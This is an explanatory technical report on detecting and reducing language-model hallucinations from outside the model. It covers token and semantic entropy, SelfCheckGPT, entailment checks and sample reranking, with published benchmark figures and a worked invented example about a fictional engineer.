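# Reducing hallucination without access to a model's internals: reranking samples, flagging uncertain text and checking claims by entailment

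## What hallucination is, and what an outside checker can see

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its sentences read smoothly whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false, or that the source supplied to it does not support. Hallucinations are harmful because they look just like the correct sentences around them, so they don't put a reader on guard as a garbled sentence would. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", one named an investment fund, and one answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know".

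Models hallucinate more about some facts than others. A model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. For a simplified version of that stage, Kalai and colleagues proved that the error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The capitals of countries occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Later training lowers the error rate, but even the strongest models still hallucinate. People who rely on a model therefore need ways to catch its false statements, and most of them can't see its inner workings.

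### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the original sentence. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied it to news summaries. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that nobody could infer from it. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries.

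Neither term indicates whether a statement is true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition is extrinsic because the source does not mention the date, and it may well be true. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were erroneous.

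Once people began to put questions to chatbots without attaching a document, they also used the word for statements that are false about the world, and the two senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on open questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that whoever runs the test name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source wins in a conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown. They count an answer as hallucinated if at least one claim in it is false, but do not automatically count unknown claims.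 The definition above is broader because it also counts claims that go beyond the source.

*HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines hallucination differently. It reserves the term for output that conflicts with the input or the training data, and treats false statements about the world as failures of factuality. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might still name Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games. That answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it fits the training data. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model, asked what the document says, answers "Paris", the answer is a hallucination because it conflicts with the input, even though Paris did host the Games.

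This split is useful because the two kinds of error have different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without teaching it anything, while access to a search engine gives it new facts. But the distinction is hard to use for someone outside the developer, who cannot search the training data, and an outdated answer misleads its reader either way. This report therefore counts both kinds of error as hallucination. The words "false" and "unsupported" are less ambiguous than "extrinsic", which Maynez and colleagues and Bang and colleagues define differently. The choice of definition also determines what a test measures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses both a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated words in answers based on retrieved documents and three HalluLens tasks that supply no documents.

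### Tokens, samples and entropy

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. Because the draws are random, samples from the same prompt can differ.

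A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With temperature T, the software replaces each probability pᵢ by

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to … interest rates", where the missing word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Researchers often use both a low and a higher temperature. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) generated the model's main answer at 0.1 and the samples for comparison at 1.

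Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

In the bank example, using natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90. If one token had probability 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, the entropy would be about 0.39. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability. For three tokens, its maximum is 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

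*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why this number should be related to truth. A model trained on many pages about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", no word gets most of the probability, so the entropy is high and the sampled word is likely to be wrong.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. The usual fix is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues do this because it works reasonably well in practice, though they acknowledge that there is little theory for it in the literature.

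An outsider seldom gets the full distribution that the entropy formula requires. Commercial interfaces return, at best, a small number K of the most probable candidates for each token, so the sum covers only those candidates, as in the definitions in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026). Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and received one. With K = 1, the formula's single term carries no information about how the rest of the probability is spread.

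Repeated sampling also exposes errors that vary between samples better than errors that stay the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that are also arbitrary because they change with the random seed. A misconception the model learned from its training data can appear in every sample, and such errors are outside the scope of their method.

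### What the checker can read

How much of this a checker can see depends on its access to the model. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detection methods into three levels of access, which are also used here. A black-box method uses only the text the model returns, including repeated answers to the same prompt, so anyone who can type a question can run one. A gray-box method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, but no internal activations. A white-box method reads hidden states or attention, which are intermediate numbers the network computes. Outsiders can run white-box methods only on models whose weights the developer has published.

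The gray level is the least stable of the three because it depends on what a company's interface returns. GPT-4 came without token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but OpenAI had added them by the time the work was published. A checker who gets no probabilities can run the text through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Pesaranghader and Li note that these measure the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

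Papers use these terms differently. Manakul and colleagues used them as above, with "grey-box" for token probabilities and "white-box" for internal states. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call token-probability methods white-box, and *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* does the same. Pawar and colleagues call token probabilities a black-box signal because some commercial interfaces return them. So do Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, where the basic score is the average token entropy of a single answer. A method with "black-box" in its title may therefore not work with a service that returns only text, and a "white-box" method may need only the token probabilities that some services return.

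Semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers spread over different meanings, can be gray-box or black-box, depending on how the checker estimates the probability of each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues either add up the likelihoods that the model gave to the answers with that meaning, which makes the method gray-box, or count the share of samples with that meaning, which makes it black-box. Bouchard and Chauhan use the counting version and list semantic entropy as black-box, with the likelihood version in a footnote, whereas Li and colleagues list it as gray-box.

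A checker may also use a document, a database or search results. Comparing an answer with a document requires only the two texts and no access to the model, so this is a black-box method however much evidence the checker uses.

### Claims and entailment

Answers are often partly true. Liu and colleagues invent a news article in which a company, TechCorp, reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. A model's summary then says TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, which puts a correct figure and a false comparison in the same sentence. Many checkers therefore first split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each state one fact.

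Whoever designs the check decides how to split a response into claims, and can split it badly. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true", which would make a careful answer look overconfident. Scores also depend on how much text is judged at once. Manakul and colleagues labelled individual sentences, while Li and colleagues labelled whole responses, and a ten-sentence response is more likely to contain an error than any one of its sentences.

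Researchers test a claim against a text using a task called natural language inference (NLI). The text is the premise, which the checker treats as true, and the claim is the hypothesis. The checker labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. With the TechCorp article as the premise, the label is entailment for "revenue was $2.1 billion", contradiction for "revenue beat expectations", and neutral for a claim about the city where TechCorp has its headquarters.

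Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. The article's statement that TechCorp's stock fell 8% entails that the stock fell, but not the reverse. The label describes only how the two texts relate, not whether either is true. A mistaken document can entail a false claim, and a claim labelled neutral may still be true even though that document doesn't support it.

An NLI model assigns these labels, usually with a probability for each. It can be a fairly small network trained for the purpose, or a general-purpose language model prompted to choose among the three labels. Farquhar and colleagues tried both and chose GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters.

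### From a score to a decision

In most detection methods, the checker produces one or more candidate answers, scores each answer or claim, compares the score with a threshold, and acts on the result. Bouchard and Chauhan predict a hallucination in an answer y if s(y) < τ, where s(y) is a confidence score between 0 and 1 and τ is the threshold. If the score measures risk instead of confidence, the inequality is reversed. The checker may then show a warning, delete or rewrite a claim, send the answer to a human reviewer, or decline to answer. Reranking, which means scoring several samples and returning the best one, needs no threshold unless the system may also decline. Pesaranghader and Li argue that the action should fit the cause, so an outdated fact should be fixed by supplying a newer document rather than by retraining the model.

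Kalai and colleagues tested one of the simplest complete pipelines. The model answers a question twice, and the same model judges whether the two answers are consistent. The system returns the first answer if they are and abstains if they are not. They ran it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their published scores for GPT-5 imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the check rejected some of them.

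Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers when it is allowed to decline. In that experiment, coverage dropped from about 93% to about 56%, while accuracy on the answered questions rose from roughly 53% to 75%. An error rate is hard to interpret without coverage, since a system that never answers makes no errors.

Detectors that flag answers are also measured by precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall, the share of false answers that are flagged. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are false, and a detector flags 25 answers, 15 of them false. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. It has also flagged 10 of the 80 true answers, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more false answers but also flags more true ones.

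Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 20 of 1,000 answers are false, the same detector, at the same recall and false-alarm rate, catches 15 of them but also flags about 122 correct answers, so its precision falls to about 11%. By contrast, 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected from GPT-3 contained inaccuracies, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have had a precision of 73%. Pawar and colleagues work at a bank, where reviewers' time is limited, and report recall at fixed false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%.

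AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random false answer as riskier than a random true one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three false answers have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two true ones have 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six false-true pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not change with the share of false answers, so it is useful for comparing detectors across datasets but does not show how many false alarms a reviewer will face.

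### The Lindqvist case

One invented example can illustrate these ideas across the different methods. A user asks a model about the engineer Mara Lindqvist. The model answers that she was born in 1884, in Uppsala, and designed the Orsa bridge. A register of engineers has an entry for her. The user also draws ten samples for the same prompt.

| Claim | Model's answer | Register | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
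| Year of birth | 1884 | 1886 | 1884 five times, 1886 three times, 1879 twice |
| Place of birth | Uppsala | Gävle | Uppsala ten times |
| Bridge she designed | Orsa bridge | Orsa bridge | Orsa bridge eight times, one other bridge twice |

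## Measuring disagreement among sampled answers

The ten samples about Mara Lindqvist gave three different birth years, and the year in the model's answer was wrong. Such disagreement is a warning sign because a model that lacks a fact usually answers anyway, and each sample gives one of several plausible answers more or less at random, whereas samples about a well-learned fact mostly agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this tendency to answer without the fact to training that rewards fluent answers more than declining.

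Farquhar and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 chat model what the protein STARD10 does. The correct answer is that it transfers lipids. One sampled answer was that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another was that it regulates the recombination of genes, and a third was that it controls the breakdown of fats. The model's main answer gave yet another role.

A model's sampled answers to a question vary more, on average, when it gets the question wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 trivia questions from OPT, an open model, and counted the distinct meanings. The average was 3.89 when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On a second dataset, where the model could read a passage containing the answer, the averages were closer, at 1.77 and 1.27. Used alone to predict errors, the count had an AUROC of 0.79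 on the trivia questions and 0.66 on the passage questions, so it is informative but far from decisive.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for passages of several sentences. To check an answer that the model wrote at temperature 0, it sends the model the same prompt several more times at temperature 1 (20 times in their experiments). It then compares each sentence of the answer with each complete sample and averages the results. In most variants the score runs from 0, when the samples support the sentence, to 1, when they don't.

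The variants differ in how they make the comparison. The NLI variant takes the sample Sⁿ as the premise and the sentence rᵢ as the hypothesis. From the network's raw outputs for entailment (zₑ) and contradiction (z_c), it computes

P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

score(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

The formula leaves out the neutral label, so a sample that never mentions the fact still contributes a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on whether the entailment or contradiction label has the higher output, although neither label fits.

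The prompt variant uses a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts 0, "No" counts 1 and anything else counts 0.5. A sample that omits a detail doesn't support it, so in this variant the omission counts against the sentence. A true detail can therefore get a high score just because it seldom appears in the samples.

The embedding variant uses BERTScore, which compares two sentences using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. For each sample, the checker finds the sentence most similar to rᵢ. The score is one minus the average of these similarities across samples. The weakness is that two sentences can score as very similar and still contradict each other, for instance if they differ only in a year.

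Another variant turns each sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. A simpler one counts words across all the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, refines this by counting words with nearly identical embeddings together, so that a synonym of a common word isn't treated as rare.

No standard test set existed in early 2023, so Manakul and colleagues made one. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled each sentence, judging 40% entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves to catch more of the target sentences. Random scoring gets an AUC-PR equal to the share of target sentences in the data.

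| Method | Any inaccurate sentence | Entirely wrong sentences, excluding wholly invented passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, embeddings | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
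| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

The scores in the first column made the method famous, but they are all inflated because nearly three quarters of the sentences were wrong to begin with. In 32 of the 238 passages, GPT-3 had invented everything. With those passages excluded and only entirely wrong sentences as targets, the best variant scored 53.2. That is well above random and above the score from GPT-3's own token probabilities, but it would leave a reviewer with many false alarms.

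Manakul and colleagues also replaced the twenty samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For the prompt variant, this barely changed the score in the first column (93.6) but raised the second to 65.3. The samples were therefore nearly as useful as the Wikipedia paragraph for the easy task, but clearly worse for the hard one.

The prompt variant needs many model calls. A passage had eight sentences on average, so checking it against twenty samples takes about 160 yes-or-no calls on top of the sampling. Manakul and colleagues suggested the NLI variant as the practical choice. The prompt variant also worked with four samples instead of twenty, as its correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

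### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores a given sentence, whereas semantic entropy scores the question by measuring how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because ordinary entropy also counts differences in wording between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris".

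The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw M answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If each of the two answers entails the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability of each group.
4. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

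Entailment has to hold both ways because a precise answer entails a vaguer one without meaning the same thing. The checker also puts the question in front of each answer, since "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Each answer is compared with only one member per group, so most questions need far fewer comparisons than the 45 possible pairs among ten answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that their NLI model correctly identified whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on the trivia set and 95.5% on the passage set.

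For the third step there are two formulas. The count-based one needs only text. If nₖ of the M answers fall in group Cₖ, then

P(Cₖ) = nₖ / M

The likelihood-weighted one uses the token probabilities. It gives each answer s a weight w(s), the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't lose out:

P(Cₖ) = Σ w(s) over the answers in Cₖ / Σ w(s) over all M answers

In both cases, semantic entropy is

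SE = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) ln P(Cₖ)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers to a question about the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two answers now form a group with probability 0.9, and semantic entropy drops to 0.33. With one sample of each answer, the count-based formula would put two thirds of the samples in the Paris group and give 0.64. The count-based and probability-based values get closer with more samples, because more likely answers turn up more often. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

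The likelihoods may also be unstable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, estimate how much a small disturbance would shift each answer's probability, and push the less stable probabilities towards higher entropy before scoring the groups. They report better detection than earlier methods across 116 experiments, most of them on small open models.

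### The Lindqvist samples

The count-based formula gives the following values for each of the three claims, in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. The last column is the share of samples that don't support the claim, which is what SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant would return if it judged every pair correctly.

| Claim | Correct? | Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
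| Born in 1884 | No | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Born in Uppsala | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Designed the Orsa bridge | Yes | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The three terms for the year are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and the two for the bridge are 0.18 and 0.32. The birthplace has a single group with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so its only term is zero.

The false birthplace therefore scores below the true bridge and looks safer. The false year scores above the bridge, as it should. With only one of the two false-true pairs in the right order, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A threshold between 0.50 and 1.03 would flag the year but not the bridge. Any threshold low enough to flag the birthplace would flag all three claims. SelfCheckGPT ranks the claims in the same order.

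### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues restricted their claims to confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next, such as a wrong year that varies between answers. Errors that every sample repeats, such as the same wrong birthplace, need other checks, for example with a second model.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in single sentences. Some of the questions come with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged whether each model's main answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer.

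Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. P(True), which gives the model its own sampled answers and prompts it to judge whether the main one is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

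The test counted every wrong answer, including those the model gave consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair, but consistent errors also hurt users, so 0.790 is the relevant figure for them.

Grouping can also go wrong when correct answers differ in detail. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The method may also work less well on very small models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question and found that semantic entropy tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. The study covered only 600 responses, but it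 is still a reason to test the method on a given model before relying on it.

### Graded similarity and small samples

Two answers either share a group or they don't, so semantic entropy treats "Granny Smith" as no closer to "apple" than "house" is. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a table of similarities between all pairs of answers. They scale the table so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and compute its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers derived from a matrix. Here the eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and also add up to 1, so the entropy formula works on them as it does on probabilities:

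KLE = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

With two answers of similarity a, the eigenvalues are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2. Their entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers (a = 0), the same as for two groups of equal size, and 0 for identical answers (a = 1), the same as for one group. At a = 0.8 the entropy is 0.33, whereas grouping two equally likely answers can give only 0 or 0.69. More generally, Nikitin and colleagues proved that for any grouping, some similarity table reproduces its semantic entropy exactly.

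The preferred version computes similarities from NLI labels in both directions, scoring entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. A further step spreads similarity along chains, so that two answers count as related if a third resembles both. The method needs no token probabilities, and it beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset tested. For Llama 2 70B, its AUROC was 0.84 on trivia and 0.76 on arithmetic, compared with 0.77 and 0.62 for semantic entropy, though P(True) came within 0.02 of it on four of the five datasets. For Falcon 40B on Google queries, it scored 0.76 to semantic entropy's 0.78, a difference within the margin of error.

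Longer answers make grouping less useful because they seldom match exactly. If ten answers form ten groups, count-based semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, skip the groups and compute what they call semantic nearest-neighbour entropy:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ )

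Here f is the similarity of two answers, and τ sets how strongly the most similar ones dominate. The exponential gives most weight to the samples closest to a given answer, so one odd sample distorts the result less than it would a plain average. Averaged over five question sets, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 for the older Llama 2 7B, whose answers were about half as long.

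Their best similarity measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. This is risky for facts, because contradictory sentences can score high. "She was born in 1884" and "She was born in 1886" can't both be true, but they share four of their five words and score 0.8. An NLI model would label this pair a contradiction.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the count-based formula underestimates the true semantic entropy when samples are small, as statistical theory predicts. Ten samples can show at most ten meanings, so the estimate can't exceed 2.30, even for a model that spreads its answers evenly over a hundred meanings, where the true value is 4.61. McCabe and colleagues estimate how many meanings the samples missed, partly from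 the number of meanings that occur exactly once, and adjust the entropy accordingly. If four of ten answers each have a meaning that no other answer shares, an eleventh could easily have a new meaning too.

Pawar and colleagues tried two such corrections on GPT-5.4, and neither changed the AUROC by more than 0.025 on any of seven datasets. The problem was that the samples varied too little. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, which made standard semantic entropy zero.

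Part of that may come from coarse grouping rather than true unanimity. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and the 99% came from financial summaries, where two long texts can look almost identical but differ in one figure. On those summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a graded entropy computed from the same embeddings reached 0.75, so the grouping had discarded useful differences. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, though, the graded version reached only 0.47. When the samples really are identical, as with Lindqvist's birthplace, a graded score has no differences to measure either.

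### From whole answers to single claims

If the checker had grouped the complete answers about Lindqvist instead of the separate claims, any difference in the year or the bridge would have put two answers in different groups. The entropy would have been between 1.03 and 1.53, depending on which years occurred with which bridges, and it would not have shown which claim was in doubt. If each answer were a paragraph with a dozen facts, almost every sample would form its own group.

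Farquhar and colleagues check a paragraph claim by claim. If they sampled the whole paragraph again and compared it sentence by sentence, the new sample might discuss a person's family where the first discussed their profession, which shows uncertainty about the order of topics and not about the facts. Instead, a language model splits the paragraph into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model then gives three short answers to each question. The checker computes semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

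One test of semantic entropy used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had withheld the riskiest 20% of claims. Most mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim. The method is also slow because it generates 18 extra answers for every claim.

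A cheaper approach leaves out the questions and looks for each claim in the samples. LUQ, a long-text method that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, scores individual sentences against the samples with an NLI model and combines the results. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, go down to single facts, which they write as triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model lists the people, things and relations in the answer and extracts the triples from each sentence. It then extracts triples from every sample using the same list, so that the same fact takes the same form everywhere. The simplest score for a fact f is the share of samples without it:

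H(f) = 1 − (number of samples that contain f) / N

Exact matching misses paraphrases, so two other versions ask a language model whether a sample's triples, or its full text, support the fact. The checker scores a sentence by taking either the average or the highest score among the sentence's facts. Taking the highest worked better, as expected, since one false fact makes a sentence false.

On the GPT-3 biographies, the full-text version had an AUC-PR of 92.5 for sentences, slightly below the 93.6 that Sawczyn and colleagues got from SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant with a newer checking model. For individual facts, it scored 93.4, while applying SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores to the facts gave 86.2. GPT-4o labeled those facts by comparing them with Wikipedia, so its mistakes affect the fact-level comparison.

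Sawczyn and colleagues also built a second dataset, with more varied questions and far fewer errors in the answers. On it, a random scorer gets 21.7, SelfCheckGPT got 46.9 and the best version of FactSelfCheck got 48.5. This suggests that much of the reason scores on the biographies exceed 90 is that GPT-3 was wrong so often.

Scoring individual facts rather than whole sentences helps most when the errors have to be corrected. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the GPT-3 biographies from its own knowledge. With no hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised that to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. They had picked the thresholds for both lists on the same biographies, so the gains might be smaller on new text.

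## Choosing one answer from several samples

When samples disagree, one of them may be better than the answer the model gave first. Reranking succeeds only if at least one of the samples, or candidates, is correct and the scoring picks it out:

accuracy = P(a correct candidate is present) × P(the system returns a correct one, given that one is present)

For Mara Lindqvist's year of birth, these two probabilities are far apart. Suppose that each sample gives 1884 with probability 0.5, the correct 1886 with 0.3 and 1879 with 0.2, the shares in the user's ten samples. Ten samples then contain 1886 at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a system that returns the most common year, breaking ties at random, is right only about 21% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. With a hundred samples the figure falls to about 1%, because the most common year is then almost always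 1884. The error in her place of birth has a different cause. All ten samples gave Uppsala, so no scoring method could have returned Gävle.

Researchers call the first probability oracle accuracy because a scorer that always recognised a correct candidate would achieve it. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with images. The candidates included a correct answer for 64.7% of the questions, while the most common answer was correct for only 33%. Of the 1,333 questions where the most common answer was wrong, 706 had no correct candidate.

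Oracle accuracy also overstates the model's ability. Each of these questions had five options, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would include the right option among 16 samples 97% of the time. Some of the missed correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a scorer could identify only with more medical knowledge than the model has.

### Counting votes

Majority vote returns the answer a that occurs most often among the sampled answers a₁ … a_N:

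â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call the method self-consistency when the samples contain worked reasoning and the system compares only the final answers. It needs only the model's text output. The most common answer wins even with less than half the votes, so the method can succeed when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right one recurs.

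Reasoning problems often meet that condition. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, science, commonsense and logic questions. A single sample was right 47.9% of the time on average. Voting among five samples raised this to 53.0%, and among 25 to 56.2%.

On factual questions, majority voting can reduce accuracy. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, fine-tuned Mistral and the larger Mixtral on questions whose answers are people, places, works and other named things. Mistral's top-ranked answer was correct for 46.6% of the questions and the majority answer for 42.3%. For Mixtral, the figures were 51.7% and 48.6%. This is not a clean test of voting, because the candidates came from a search that penalises similar answers,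 so an answer's frequency was less informative than it would be among random samples.

Paragraphs almost never match word for word, so free text needs another way to vote. One option is to group the samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and return a member of the largest group. Universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the grouping. It puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model M which is the most consistent with the rest:

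î = M(x, y₁, …, y_N)

Here x is the question, and the reply î is the number of the chosen sample. This method produces no numerical score to inspect, and the result depends on how well the model compares several long texts at once. Even if it compares them perfectly, it will choose 1884 for Lindqvist, because most of the samples contain that answer.

### Scoring each candidate

Best-of-N drops the vote. It gives each candidate its own score and returns the candidate with the highest:

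y* = argmaxᵢ s(yᵢ)

The difficulty is finding a good s. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tried two scores under the name Certainty-based Response Ranking. The gray-box score is the mean log-probability of the response's n tokens:

s(y) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The black-box score measures agreement. An NLI model estimates the probability that two candidates entail each other, and each candidate's score is the sum over the others:

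AS(yᵢ) = Σⱼ Entail(yᵢ, yⱼ)

This amounts to a majority vote for free text in which candidates can give each other partial support.

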